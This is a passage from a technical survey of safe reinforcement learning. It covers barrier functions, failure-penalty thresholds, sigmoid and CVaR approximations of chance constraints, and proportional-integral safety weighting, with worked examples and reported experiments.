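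The barrier is also hard to optimise near the limit. Its second derivative with respect to average cost has size 1/(t × slack²), which for t = 20 is 0.2 at a slack of 0.5 and 20 at a slack of 0.05. Gradient steps that are stable at the first point may be a hundred times too large at the second. The barrier's infinite value at the limit does not prevent such a step, because the algorithm evaluates the barrier only before and after each update, and a single update can move the average cost past the limit. A larger t makes this worse because, although it lowers the barrier's weight at any given slack, the policy settles closer to the limit, where the curvature is greater.

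Even a policy safely below the limit can appear to violate it, because the agent must estimate its slack from a few episodes. If the true slack is 5 and the estimate is roughly normal with a standard error of 5, it has the wrong sign about 16% of the time. For the rare-disaster policy, a standard error of 5 takes 76 episodes. With 20 episodes, there are three main outcomes at t = 20:

| Disasters in 20 episodes | Probability | Estimated slack | Implied weight |
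|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 15 | 0.003 |
| One | 38% | 5 | 0.01 |
| Two or more | 26% | −5 or lower | negative |

The steady policy's slack estimate is always 5, and the borderline policy's has the wrong sign in only about one batch in 50,000. The barrier is the same for all three policies when computed from their true average costs, but in practice it is much less reliable for the policy with disasters.

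### Smoothed barriers and recovery steps

A smoothed barrier replaces the logarithm with a finite function when the slack is small or negative. Write z for the slack and choose a small positive switching point z₀. The simplest version continues the logarithm along its tangent:

φ(z) = (1/t) log z, if z ≥ z₀

φ(z) = (1/t) [ log z₀ + (z − z₀)/z₀ ], if z < z₀

This function is defined everywhere, so training can begin from an unsafe policy, and the cost weight never exceeds 1/(t × z₀). With t = 20 and z₀ = 0.5, the cap is 0.1. The cap also removes the guarantee that the agent never benefits from exceeding the limit. If one more unit of cost brings more than 0.1 in reward, the agent gains by exceeding it. The same trade-off applies to P3O, another baseline in Belouadah and colleagues' comparison, which penalizes any excess over the limit in proportion to its size. They note that its penalty factor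 must be at least as large as the Lagrange multiplier at the constrained optimum, which the designer doesn't know beforehand.

A quadratic continuation avoids the cap. If it matches the logarithm's value, slope and curvature at z₀, the weight below that point is:

(1/t) [ 1/z₀ + (z₀ − z)/z₀² ]

With the same settings, the weight is 1.2 at a slack of −5 and keeps growing as the violation increases. But large weights amplify errors in the estimated gradient, so z₀ should not be too small.

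C-TRPO instead uses a recovery step, minimising cost alone whenever the current policy exceeds the limit. C-TRPO also builds a barrier into the permitted size of each policy change. In Belouadah and colleagues' results, it finished within the limit on six of the nine tasks, compared with one for IPO. The two algorithms differ in several other ways, so the recovery step may account for only part of the improvement.

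### Safe exploration and its sample cost

Ni and Kamgarpour (2025), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, prove that a logarithmic barrier can keep an agent within the limit throughout learning. They use LB-SGD, which Usmanova and colleagues developed for general optimisation problems, to maximise expected discounted reward plus η log(slack), where η corresponds to 1/t. Before each update, the algorithm computes a conservative lower estimate of the slack and chooses a step small enough to keep the next policy within the limit.

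With high probability, every policy then satisfies the limit on average cost, with slack above a fixed multiple of η. The cost of a single episode may still exceed the limit.

The safety guarantee needs three assumptions. The logarithm of the policy's action probabilities must have bounded first and second derivatives. The agent must start with a policy known to satisfy the limit with some slack. Near the limit, there must always be a direction of parameter change that increases the slack at no less than a minimum rate. Without this last condition, the slack could shrink to the order of exp(−1/η), and estimating the gradient would take an enormous number of episodes.

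Finding a nearly optimal policy requires two further assumptions. The policy must keep exploring, which excludes softmax policies (a common type for discrete actions) once they become almost deterministic. The set of available policies must also be rich enough to approximate the best one.

The number of episodes needed to estimate the barrier's gradient accurately depends mainly on the slack, z. The gradient is η∇z/z, so a small error e in estimating z changes it by an amount proportional to ηe/z². To keep that change constant as z shrinks, e must shrink in proportion to z². The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of episodes, so the number of episodes must grow as 1/z⁴, which means that halving the slack requires 16 times as many.

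To come within ε of the best reward, η must be about ε, and the slack may become that small too. Each update then needs on the order of ε⁻⁴ episodes, and the algorithm needs about ε⁻² updates, for a total of ε⁻⁶ episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors. A comparable method that only keeps the average violation over training at zero needs ε⁻⁴. Making ε ten times smaller takes a million times as much data with the barrier and 10,000 times as much with the other method. The barrier method's bound also contains a factor of (1/(1 − γ))²² for a single constraint. This factor is 10⁴⁴ at γ = 0.99, so the bound shows how the data requirement grows as ε shrinks but doesn't estimate how much data a real agent would need.

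Ni and Kamgarpour tested LB-SGD on a 6 × 6 grid with two hazardous areas, using 3,000 episodes per update. After 4,000 updates, or 12 million episodes, the policy was about 0.02 from the limit. IPO also stayed safe and came closer to the best reward in less time, but only after the researchers tuned its fixed step size by hand. LB-SGD sets its step size automatically but progresses more slowly. A bad step can still occasionally produce an unsafe policy, so their implementation returns to earlier policies when necessary and continues with more episodes and smaller steps.

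### A barrier on state occupancy

A barrier can also limit how much of its time an agent spends in unsafe states. The occupancy of a state and action is the expected discounted number of times that the agent visits the state and takes the action. Multiplying by 1 − γ makes the occupancies sum to 1. Zhang, Bedi and colleagues (2020), in *Cautious Reinforcement Learning via Distributional Risk in the Dual Domain*, treat the whole table of occupancies as the variable to optimise. To keep an agent in a safe set for more than a share 1 − δ of the time, they add the penalty:

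−log( share of time in the safe set − (1 − δ) )

If the agent must be safe 90% of the time and is safe 95% of the time, the slack is 0.05 and the penalty is 3.0.

Both the expected reward and the share of safe time are linear in the occupancies, so the problem is convex. A policy with zero gradient is then a global optimum, and the step in IPO's proof that fails for neural networks becomes valid. The agent recovers its policy by dividing the occupancy of each action in a state by the state's total occupancy. However, the method needs a finite table of states and actions, and Zhang and colleagues also assume a simulator that can sample transitions from any state-action pair.

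Like IPO, the occupancy barrier does not account for how cost is spread across episodes. If each step in an unsafe state costs 1, the share of unsafe time is the average discounted cost multiplied by 1 − γ. An agent that spends every step of 5% of its episodes in unsafe states has the same occupancy as one that spends 5% of every episode there. The barrier also differs from a penalty for reaching a failure state and from a probabilistic barrier certificate, which bounds the chance of ever reaching one.

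Occupancies allow penalties that are not sums of step costs. Zhang and colleagues suggest penalising the largest share of time an agent spends in any one of several danger areas. This penalty would favour an agent that spends 2% of its time in each of three areas over one that spends 6% in a single area.

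## How large a penalty for failure must be: safe value functions

A limit on average cost does not suit failures such as falls or collisions, which can end an episode and wreck the robot. Designers usually subtract a penalty p from the reward whenever the agent enters a failure state, and choose p by trial and error. An infinite penalty forbids failure but gives a learning agent no signal it can use to improve. In some problems a finite penalty is enough, and there is a formula for how large it must be.

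### Infinite penalties

With an infinite penalty, every policy with a positive chance of failure scores minus infinity. A policy that fails once in a million episodes gets the same score as one that fails every time, so the agent can't tell from their scores that the first is better. An untrained agent's policy usually has some chance of failure, and so do all the policies close to it, so no small change raises its score. The barrier on one episode's cost has the same problem, since only the steady policy gets a finite score.

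Infinite penalties can work when the designer knows how the system behaves. Li, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Off-Policy Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Based Constrained Robust Optimal Control*, use a penalty that grows to infinity at the boundary of the permitted region. They assume known dynamics, disturbances with a known bound and a starting point inside the region. The controller can then stay where the penalty is finite and its slope indicates which direction is safer.

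### The threshold theorem

Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, study finite penalties in deterministic systems. Failure can become unavoidable before the agent reaches a failure state, as when a car is moving too fast to stop before a wall. They therefore use the viability kernel, the set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever. Once the agent leaves this set, it fails within a finite time whatever it does.

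For a given penalty, the value function gives the highest achievable discounted reward minus discounted penalty from each state. Massiani and colleagues call it a safe value function if every policy that achieves it avoids failure from all states in the viability kernel and earns as much reward as any safe policy can. This must hold for every optimal policy because a learning algorithm may return any of them.

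They prove that there is a finite threshold p* above which every penalty produces a safe value function. Suppose the agent has left the viability kernel. Let T be the largest number of steps for which it can put off failure, and r_out the highest reward per step outside the kernel. Its score is then at most:

r_out × (1 − γ^(T+1)) / (1 − γ) − pγ^T

The first term is the most reward it could collect before failing, and the second is the penalty at its most heavily discounted. Raising p lowers this score without limit but has no effect on a policy that stays inside the kernel, so at some point leaving becomes worse than staying. Counting the reward for the step that crosses the boundary as well gives:

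p* = [ r_out × (1 − γ^(T+1)) / (1 − γ) + (r_cross − r_stay)/γ − V_min ] / γ^T

Here r_cross is the highest reward for any action that leads outside the kernel, r_stay is the lowest reward for any action that keeps the agent inside, and V_min is the lowest score that the best safe policy gets from any state in the kernel. The formula assumes the worst case throughout, so a smaller penalty is often enough.

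### Delayed failure and discounting

The factor γ^T in the denominator can make the threshold very large. At a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of 1,000 incurred 500 steps ahead is discounted to about 6.6. An agent that receives a reward of 0.1 per step in the meantime accumulates a discounted total of 9.9, so it will choose to fail if the safe alternative gives no reward.

The table gives p* when the agent can earn 1 per step outside the viability kernel and may earn nothing inside it.

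| Longest delay before failure | p* at γ = 0.99 | p* at γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 13 | 12 |
| 100 steps | 177 | 107 |
| 500 steps | 15,300 | 652 |
| 1,000 steps | 2.3 million | 1,720 |

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) applies the penalty at every step after failure instead of once. By the same reasoning, the penalty must be about 151 per step for a delay of 500 steps and γ = 0.99. Since the penalty continues forever, its discounted total is about 15,100, almost the same as the single penalty.

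A longer planning horizon doesn't always lower the threshold. In one of Massiani and colleagues' examples, a robot drives along a shelf of length 1 at a speed of 0.2. It loses 1 per unit of time on the shelf, gains 1 per unit of time during a fall, which lasts 1 unit, and receives nothing once it reaches the far end. Without discounting, driving from the edge to the far end returns −5 and falling returns 1 − p, so the penalty p must exceed 6 to make driving the better choice.

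With discounting, a reward at time t has weight exp(−t/τ), where τ is the agent's time horizon. The threshold is 27 for τ = 0.25, 4.4 for τ = 1 and 5.4 for τ = 10. It is highest for the short-sighted agent, which discounts the penalty heavily. It rises slightly from τ = 1 to τ = 10 because a far-sighted agent gives more weight to the long, unpleasant drive. If the fall lasts 5 units instead of 1, the threshold at τ = 1 rises from 4.4 to 295. It is therefore better to penalise the robot as it leaves the shelf than when it hits the ground.

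### How the task reward changes the threshold

A second example is a simplified satellite that fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. With γ = 0.6 and a reward only for resting at the target orbit, any positive penalty is enough, because the agent receives no reward in states that lead to failure.

Designers often add easier rewards to speed up learning, but these can raise the penalty required. When Massiani and colleagues rewarded the satellite for being near the target height at any speed, it could earn reward while passing that height on the way to failure, and the required penalty was 111. When they instead penalised high speed and thruster use, the penalty had to be at least 136, because some safe states now had low values.

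In theory, every penalty above the threshold gives the same optimal policy, but a very large one can discourage exploration and make the values hard to compute. The researchers therefore recommend the smallest penalty that is large enough, although designers seldom know T or the viability kernel well enough to calculate it.

### Where the theorem stops applying

The theorem requires a single bound T on the delay before failure. Many smooth physical models have no such bound. A pencil balanced almost upright will fall, but it takes longer to fall the closer it starts to vertical. A model with finitely many states avoids this problem. Neural networks cause a different problem, because changing the estimated value of an unsafe state can also change the estimates for safe ones. It is an open question whether a finite penalty still guarantees safety with neural networks.

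Safety has to be defined differently when there is noise. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the viability kernel as the states from which a policy can avoid failure despite any adversarial disturbance. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires only safety with probability 1 − δ over a fixed number of steps. Massiani and colleagues expect their theorem to extend to the first definition. But if noise can push the agent into failure from any state, the viability kernel is empty, and a huge penalty makes the agent give up almost any reward for a tiny reduction in risk.

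A single penalty also cannot specify an acceptable level of risk. Suppose that failure means exceeding the cost limit of 25 and that the designer accepts failure in 2% of episodes. The shortcut earns the delivery robot 1 more reward than the steady route but fails 5% of the time, so the best acceptable policy takes it 40% of the time. If the penalty p is below 20, the robot always takes the shortcut, and if p is above 20, it never does. At exactly 20, every mixture of the two routes has the same score, including always taking the shortcut, which fails too often. Massiani and colleagues use a similar example to show that even the ideal penalty can leave an unsafe policy among the optimal ones.

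A designer who wants the lowest possible failure probability can still use a finite penalty in a noisy environment. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, prove that a penalty is large enough if it exceeds:

(r_max − r_min) × H / Δ

Rewards lie between r_min and r_max, H is the longest expected episode under any policy that eventually stops, and Δ is roughly the smallest difference in failure probability between two policies. The numerator, (r_max − r_min)H, is an upper bound on the reward an unsafe policy can gain, and Δ is a lower bound on the extra risk it takes. With a reward range of 1 and H = 20, the threshold is 400 if Δ = 0.05 and 20,000 if Δ = 0.001. Nangue Tasse and colleagues also claim that any smaller penalty leaves the optimal policy unsafe, but this can't be true in general, because an agent that earns reward only at a safe goal may need no penalty.

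Their practical algorithm takes the penalty from the range of the agent's value estimates and treats Δ as 1. They tested it on a Safety Gym navigation task in which any collision ended the episode. Over 10 runs, it failed far less often than CPO and a Lagrange-multiplier method, both with a cost limit of zero, but earned less reward.

Entropy regularisation weakens the guarantee even without noise in the environment. It adds a bonus for random behaviour, usually to help exploration. The optimal policy then chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(q/α), where q is the action's value and α sets the size of the bonus. An unsafe action whose value is 50 below that of the best action is 0.007 times as likely as the best action at α = 10 and 0.37 times as likely at α = 50. No finite penalty reduces the probability of an unsafe action to zero. However, Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues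 (2025) prove in *Viability of Future Actions* that when the penalty is above a finite threshold, the most likely action in every viable state is safe. A designer can therefore train with the bonus and deploy only the most likely actions. In their tests on a simulated pendulum and a hopping robot, policies trained with a larger α also withstood more noise in their actions.

### Learning the safety question separately

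An infinite penalty is useful when the agent only has to learn whether an action can be safe. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, use a damage signal D that is 1 when something goes wrong and 0 otherwise. The quantity log(1 − D) is then zero for a harmless step and minus infinity for a damaging one. They define a hard-barrier value function:

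B(s, a) = E[ log(1 − D) + max over a′ of B(s′, a′) ]

The barrier value B(s, a) is zero if some policy can guarantee no damage after action a in state s, and minus infinity otherwise. A policy's full value is its ordinary reward value plus its barrier value, so the agent can learn the two separately.

The algorithm starts by treating every action as safe. When an action causes damage, the algorithm rules it out permanently. When it has ruled out every action in a state, it also rules out any action that has led to that state. One such outcome is enough to rule out an action, because any chance of damage makes the action's value minus infinity. The algorithm never rules out a safe action, and it doesn't require choosing a penalty size.

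Castellano and colleagues prove that the expected number of samples needed to find all unsafe actions is at most:

(L + 1) × (SA/ρ) × log(SA + 1)

SA is the number of state-action pairs, ρ is the smallest non-zero transition probability, and L is the longest delay before damage can appear. This bound grows only linearly with delay, whereas the finite-penalty threshold grows exponentially. But the agent has to suffer damage to learn, and if every action carries some risk, however small, it rules out every action. An extension allows a fixed amount of damage per episode by adding the remaining damage budget to the state.

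In a simulated test, a robot first spent two million episodes learning the barrier for a square room with an obstacle. It then learned to reach a goal using only actions that the barrier allowed. After training, it reached the goal in all 100 trials, compared with 49 for ordinary Q-learning with a collision penalty of 100. The comparison doesn't count the two million episodes spent learning the barrier. The ordinary agent probably failed because its learning was incomplete, since the best policy under its penalty would also reach the goal.

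### Comparing four safety terms

*Safe Policy Search Using Gaussian Process Models* (Polymenakos, Abate and Roberts, 2017) compares several ways of including safety in the objective. The agent learns a Gaussian process model, which predicts each future state as a normal distribution. It uses the model to calculate the probability qₜ that the system is safe at each step t, and multiplies these probabilities to estimate the probability Q that the whole episode is safe. Training maximises expected reward plus a weight ξ times a safety term. Whichever safety term it uses, the agent runs a policy on the real system only if the estimated Q exceeds a threshold, here 0.9. It raises ξ after a policy fails this check and lowers it when a policy is safer than necessary.

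In the main test, two cars approach a junction and the agent controls one of them. The four safety terms are Q itself, smooth exponential penalties near the unsafe states, log Q, and the sum of the qₜ. (These exponentials depend on the state at each step, unlike the exponential objective, which uses the whole episode's cost.) Each term had 32 runs of up to 15 episodes on the real system, which was itself a simulation.

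| | Q | Exponential | log Q | Sum of qₜ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 12 | 8 | 4 | 11 |
| Episodes run | 327 | 412 | 166 | 315 |
| Collisions per 100 episodes | 3.7 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| Average task cost | 8.75 | 9.19 | 8.78 | 9.28 |
| Unsolved runs | 0 | 0 | 4 | 6 |

The log version had the fewest collisions partly because it ran the fewest episodes. The exponential penalties had the fewest collisions per episode, but the differences are too small to rank the penalties on safety. All four rates are well below the permitted 10%. The unsolved runs are more informative, because in them the search never produced a suitable controller.

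Log Q left four runs unsolved, and Polymenakos and colleagues infer that it was harder to optimise. One might expect the opposite, because log Q has the same maximum as Q and a larger gradient when Q is small. Evidently, a term can match the goal more closely and still be hard to optimise.

Maximising the sum can select the less safe of two policies. Over ten steps, a policy with a single 50% risk has a sum of 9.5 and a 50% chance of staying safe. A policy with a 6% risk at every step has a sum of only 9.4, but a 54% chance of staying safe if the risks are independent. Even Q is only an approximation, because multiplying the qₜ ignores the dependence between neighbouring steps. If the same prediction error creates a 10% risk at five steps in a row, the true chance of staying safe may be 90%, while the product is 59%.

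An imperfect term does less harm in this design because the agent checks Q before running any policy. The weight ξ mattered a lot in a separate test with fixed exponential penalties and no such check. In 720 episodes, the agent had 614 collisions with ξ at 1, 32 with ξ at 10 and 81 with ξ at 20. By the threshold theorem, increasing the penalty should do no harm once it is large enough, but here the largest weight led to more collisions than the middle one.

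The ranking at the junction may not apply to other tasks. The researchers report results for the summed version, which had left the most runs unsolved at the junction, on controlling the temperature of two rooms and on a swimming robot. It kept the rooms within their temperature limit in every episode, almost as accurately as unconstrained control. The swimmer violated its joint limits in an average of 1 episode out of 10, the rate the safety check allowed.

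## Replacing the violation count with a sigmoid

A chance constraint states how often an agent may exceed the cost limit, which a fixed penalty for failure cannot do. It is hard to optimise because the violation count jumps from 0 to 1 at the limit and is flat everywhere else, so a slight change in an episode's cost almost never changes the count. A soft threshold replaces the jump with a smooth S-shaped curve, or sigmoid. The usual choice is the logistic function:

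σ((C − d)/τ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(C − d)/τ))

The smoothing width τ has the same units as the cost. The sigmoid rises from about 0.05 at 3τ below the cost limit to 0.5 at the limit and about 0.95 at 3τ above it.

### How the width changes the ranking

| Policy | True violation probability | Soft threshold, width 1 | Soft threshold, width 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0 | 0.007 | 0.378 |
| Rare-disaster | 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.223 |
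| Borderline | 0.5 | 0.366 | 0.387 |

At width 1, the soft threshold ranks the three policies correctly, which no convex penalty can do. Its values for the steady and rare-disaster policies are almost exact. The borderline policy's value is too low because a cost of 26 is one width above the limit and so counts as only 0.73 of a violation. A designer who required a value below 0.4 would accept this policy, although it exceeds the limit in half its episodes.

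At width 10, the rare-disaster policy beats the steady one. The steady policy's cost of 20 is only half a width below the limit, so every episode counts as 0.38 of a violation. The rare-disaster policy's ordinary episodes count as 0.18 each, and a disaster counts as at most 1. As the width grows, the rare-disaster policy overtakes the steady one at about 1.7. With a width in the thousands, the curve is almost straight over the whole range of costs, so the soft threshold ranks policies by average cost.

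The soft threshold is also the exact violation probability of a noisier cost. If L is a random number from the standard logistic distribution, then:

E[σ((C − d)/τ)] = P(C + τL > d)

When C has a smooth density f and τ is small, the added noise changes the violation probability by about −1.64 τ² f′(d). The density is usually decreasing at the limit d, so f′(d) is negative and the soft threshold overestimates the violation probability. For a normally distributed cost with mean 15 and standard deviation 5, the true probability of exceeding 25 is 0.023, and a soft threshold with τ = 1 gives 0.030. Halving τ cuts the error to about a quarter.

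### Vanishing gradients

A narrow width has the drawback of making the penalty almost flat away from the limit. The slope of the soft threshold is σ(1 − σ)/τ, which is greatest at the limit and shrinks exponentially on both sides. At width 1, the slope is 0.25 at a cost of 25, 0.007 at 30 and about 10⁻⁸⁰ at 210, which a computer rounds to zero. The penalty is 0.993 at 30 and 1.000 at 210. An optimiser that follows the slope therefore gets no benefit from making a disaster less severe unless it can bring the cost close to the limit.

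This can also stop an unsafe agent from learning. If every episode costs about 60, the slope at width 1 is below 10⁻¹⁵. At width 10 it is 0.003, which is small but usable. A common remedy is to start with a wide curve and narrow it as the policy improves.

Narrowing the curve also makes gradient estimates noisier, because only episodes whose cost is within a few widths τ of the limit contribute much. The variance grows in proportion to 1/τ, while the bias shrinks in proportion to τ². This applies to methods that differentiate the cost, not to the likelihood-ratio method, which can use the raw count.

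### CVaR as a convex bound

A designer who wants a guarantee needs a function that never falls below the violation count. The simplest convex one is a hinge:

max(0, 1 + (C − d)/t), with t > 0

The hinge is zero up to a cost of d − t, reaches 1 at the limit and keeps rising in a straight line. If its average is at most α for some t, the violation probability is at most α too. Writing η for d − t and rearranging turns this condition into:

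η + E[max(C − η, 0)]/α ≤ d

Minimizing the left-hand side over η gives the CVaR of the worst fraction α of episodes, so keeping this CVaR at or below the limit guarantees P(C > d) ≤ α. Cao and Zavala (2020) note in *A Sigmoidal Approximation for Chance-Constrained Nonlinear Programs* that the hinge is the tightest convex bound on the count.

Even the tightest convex bound can be very loose, because under the hinge one large excess counts as many violations. Suppose the designer accepts violations in 10% of episodes. The rare-disaster policy violates the limit in only 5%, but its CVaR at the 10% level is 110. Bringing the CVaR down to 25 would require the cost of a disaster to be at most 40. A CVaR constraint therefore limits the size of violations as well as their frequency, which is needlessly strict if every violation is equally bad.

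*Interaction-aware Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Schuurmans and Patrinos, 2022) compares the hinge with a sigmoid on a small example. A random quantity takes four evenly spaced values from −5 to 2, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02. Only the highest value is positive and counts as a violation, so the true violation probability is 0.02, within the permitted 0.05. The hinge from the CVaR calculation takes the values 0, 0, 0 and 7, so its average is 0.14, seven times the true probability. A less steep hinge would give 0.105, still more than twice the permitted level.

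The sigmoid is a logistic curve scaled to a maximum height of 1.33 and shifted slightly to the left so that it equals 1 where violations begin. It never falls below the violation count. Its average is 0.037, about 1.85 times the true value, and the example is correctly accepted when the sigmoid replaces the count.

Wang and colleagues use this kind of sigmoid in a planner for changing lanes on a motorway. The planner predicts whether the driver behind in the next lane will brake or speed up, and limits the estimated chance of a collision to 5% at each predicted step. Because the vehicles' movements already make the planning problem non-convex, a convex bound offers little advantage. The same argument applies to a neural network policy. The planner caused no collisions in 350 simulated runs, but the experiment compared ways of predicting the other driver's behaviour and did not include a planner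 that used the hinge.

### Cao and Zavala's sigmoidal bound

Cao and Zavala designed a sigmoid that bounds the violation count and can start from a CVaR solution. They work on general optimisation problems with random data, not on reinforcement learning. In terms of the smoothing width (their own τ is its inverse), the function is:

ψ(C) = max(0, 2(1 + μ) / (μ + exp(−(C − d)/τ)) − 1)

The parameter μ is positive. At the limit, the exponential is 1, so the fraction is 2 and ψ is 1. Above the limit, ψ rises towards 1 + 2/μ. Below the limit, it falls, reaching zero at a distance of τ log(2 + μ). Since ψ is at least 1 for every violation and never negative, its average is at least the violation probability.

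The average can exceed the violation probability for two reasons. Episodes just below the limit count as partial violations, and each real violation counts as up to 1 + 2/μ. If L bounds the density of the cost just below the limit, the total error is at most:

Lτ log(2 + μ) + 2/μ

μ must therefore grow as the curve gets steeper. With μ = 10 and a width of 1, the steady, rare-disaster and borderline policies score 0, 0.060 and 0.561, slightly above their true violation probabilities. With a width of 10, they score 0.889, 0.553 and 0.855. These are still upper bounds on the violation probabilities, but the steady policy now ranks last.

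### Starting from a CVaR solution

A sigmoid with badly chosen parameters may be so conservative that no solution satisfies it, or so steep that the solver fails. Cao and Zavala avoid guessing by first solving the problem with a CVaR constraint. That solution comes with a threshold η below the limit, and they set the width to:

τ = 2(d − η)/(μ + 1)

With this width, the sigmoid and the CVaR hinge both equal 1 at the limit and have the same slope there. Cao and Zavala prove that for μ of about 2.5 or more, the sigmoid then lies on or below the hinge for every value of the cost. Any solution that satisfies the CVaR constraint therefore also satisfies the sigmoid constraint, so the solver can start from the CVaR solution and return a result that is no worse.

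The algorithm then doubles μ, recalculates the width and solves again from the previous solution. If η is 10 below the limit, the first width is 5.7, the sigmoid begins to rise 8.6 below the limit, and a large violation counts as 1.8. When μ reaches 80, the width is 0.25, the rise begins 1.1 below the limit, and a large violation counts as 1.025. Each stage relaxes the constraint, so the best achievable result cannot get worse, although in practice the solver finds only local optima.

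Cao and Zavala tested the method on three design problems. In the first, a farmer divides land between crops, one of which has an uncertain yield, and must make a profit of at least $50,000 with 95% probability. In the second, a wind turbine should produce as much power as possible while keeping its peak mechanical load below a threshold in half of all wind conditions. In the third, a flare that burns off waste gas must keep the heat at ground level below a threshold with 95% probability. The percentages in brackets show how often each solution met its requirement.

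| Problem | CVaR constraint | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| Farm, expected profit | $76,455 (97.8%) | $85,472 (95.3%) |
| Wind turbine, average power | 3.548 MW (74.8%) | 3.865 MW (58.3%) |
| Gas flare, construction cost | $121,170 (97.9%) | $109,488 (95.1%) |

The farm problem is small enough to solve exactly, and its best possible profit is $86,431. The sigmoid closed about 90% of the gap between the CVaR solution and this optimum before the solver became unstable. On the other two problems, it produced 8.9% more power and cut the construction cost by 9.6%.

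On the turbine, results depended on the starting point. An earlier smooth sigmoid, which has no rule for choosing its parameters, gave no feasible solution at the five largest of ten widths, and the solver failed at the smallest. Its best result was 3.749 MW.

The gains depend on how many violations the designer allows. When the turbine had to stay within the load threshold in 95% of conditions, neither the CVaR solution nor either sigmoid did better than a design that stayed within it in all conditions. The percentages seem to come from the same scenarios that the solver used. With 2,000 scenarios, the sampling error of a 5% failure rate is about half a percentage point, so a flare that passes in 95.1% of them could easily fall short of 95% on new ones.

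### Sigmoids that approximate without bounding

A plain logistic curve does not provide the guarantee. *A stochastic approximation method for approximating the efficient frontier* (Kannan and Luedtke, 2018) uses one to minimise the violation probability for each of a series of limits on the main objective. The results show the designer how much risk each improvement in the objective would add.

They also describe two versions of a cubic curve. The first rises from 0 to 1 just below the limit, so it never underestimates violations, while the second rises just above the limit and never overestimates them. At width 10, the first version gives the steady and borderline policies the same score of 0.5. The second gives the borderline policy 0.014, because it counts an excess of 1 as almost 0.

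Kannan and Luedtke use data to set the initial width so that the distances from the limit, divided by the width, mostly lie between −1 and 1 without clustering at zero. This keeps the gradients from vanishing. The algorithm then shrinks the width in stages, starting each stage from the best solution so far. At every stage it estimates each candidate's risk by counting violations in a separate fixed sample, so error in the logistic approximation may lead the search to a worse solution but does not distort the reported risk.

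Hendriks, Holdsworth and colleagues (2021), in *Data to Controller for Nonlinear Systems*, also sharpen a logistic curve towards the raw count, in a controller that learns an uncertain model as it runs. The permitted violation probability is a variable that the optimiser can raise when the constraint would otherwise have no solution, and the objective penalises each increase. On a simulated pendulum, each control decision took about 200 seconds to compute, although the controller was meant to act every 25 milliseconds.

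### Learning through a differentiable model

Peng, Duan and colleagues use a soft threshold in reinforcement learning in *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian* (2021). Their agent has a model that predicts the next state from the current state, the action and random noise. If the noise is held fixed, a program can differentiate the predicted trajectory with respect to the policy's parameters. Differentiating through the model is often much more efficient than the likelihood-ratio method, but it doesn't work on a violation count, because the count's derivative is zero wherever it exists.

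The constraint requires the agent to stay safe at every one of N steps with probability at least 1 − δ. Let mₜ be the safety margin at step t, positive when the state is safe. The smooth replacement for a yes-or-no safety check is:

φ(m) = (1 + b₁τ) / (1 + b₂τ exp(−m/τ))

with constants b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 0.45 in the experiments. φ is close to 1 in safe states and close to 0 in clearly unsafe ones. The estimate of the probability that the whole trajectory is safe is:

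Φ = E[ φ(m₁) × φ(m₂) × … × φ(m_N) ]

A product of yes-or-no checks is 1 only if every step is safe. Taking this product within each trajectory before averaging accounts for dependence between steps, unlike Polymenakos and colleagues' method, which multiplies separate step probabilities.

Under mild conditions, the gradient of Φ approaches the gradient of the true safety probability as the width approaches zero. But at any positive width, φ is slightly above 1 in safe states and above 0 in unsafe ones, so Φ overestimates safety, possibly by a large factor. In a test with a real robot, τ was 0.07 and N was 25, so a safe trajectory could score up to 1.07²⁵, or about 5.4. With margins in metres, a step at which the robot just touched an obstacle would still score 0.95. Peng and colleagues use Φ only for the direction of the update and measure safety by counting safe trajectories among 4,096 simulated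 ones.

### Setting the weight on safety

The update adds the gradient of Φ, multiplied by a weight λ, to the gradient of the reward. Peng and colleagues set λ by analogy with a feedback controller, such as a thermostat. Let Δ be the shortfall, the required safety probability minus the measured one. A penalty method makes λ proportional to the current shortfall, so λ falls to zero as soon as the policy meets the requirement, and training either settles short of it or oscillates. A Lagrange multiplier instead adds up past shortfalls, so it reacts late and tends to overshoot. The proportional-integral method combines the two:

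λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I)

I is the running sum of shortfalls, never less than zero, and K_P and K_I are constants.

The sum can grow far faster than it shrinks. With a requirement of 99.9%, one update at a measured safety of 50% adds 0.499 to the sum. Safety can't exceed 100%, so each later update removes at most 0.001, and undoing the addition takes 499 perfectly safe updates. During those updates, the agent is much too cautious. When the shortfall is above a threshold (0.2 in the simulations), the "separated" version adds nothing to the sum, and when it is moderately large, it adds only a fraction of the shortfall.

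In the main simulation, a car earned reward for driving fast and close behind another car but had to stay more than 2 metres away for 40 steps. The separated method met both safety requirements tested, 90% and 99.9%, over five runs at each, without regular oscillations. The penalty method missed both requirements at both weights tested. The Lagrange multiplier roughly met them but earned less reward, and it oscillated at the 90% requirement. In a separate test that started from unsafe policies, the version without separation became completely safe and then stayed too cautious.

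The model-based gradient reached the 99.9% safety requirement in about 250 updates, at least five times faster than a version that computed the safety gradient with PPO. This shows the value of a differentiable model, which the sigmoid makes usable. However, the agent had an exact model of the simulated system, including the noise distribution. The method also aims for the required safety level with no margin above it. Across 13 combinations of controller settings at the 90% requirement, average safety ranged from 88.2% to 91.6%, and six combinations finished below 90%.

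Peng and colleagues then trained a policy in simulation for a wheeled robot to follow a path while keeping its distance from a moving obstacle with 99% probability. They tested the policy on the real robot in five scenarios, including two in which the obstacle was deliberately moved to block its way. The robot avoided the obstacle each time and kept the specified distance most of the time. Five tests are too few to check a 99% requirement, since a robot with a 20% chance of colliding in each test would still have a 33% chance of passing all five.

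## Constraining the violation probability directly

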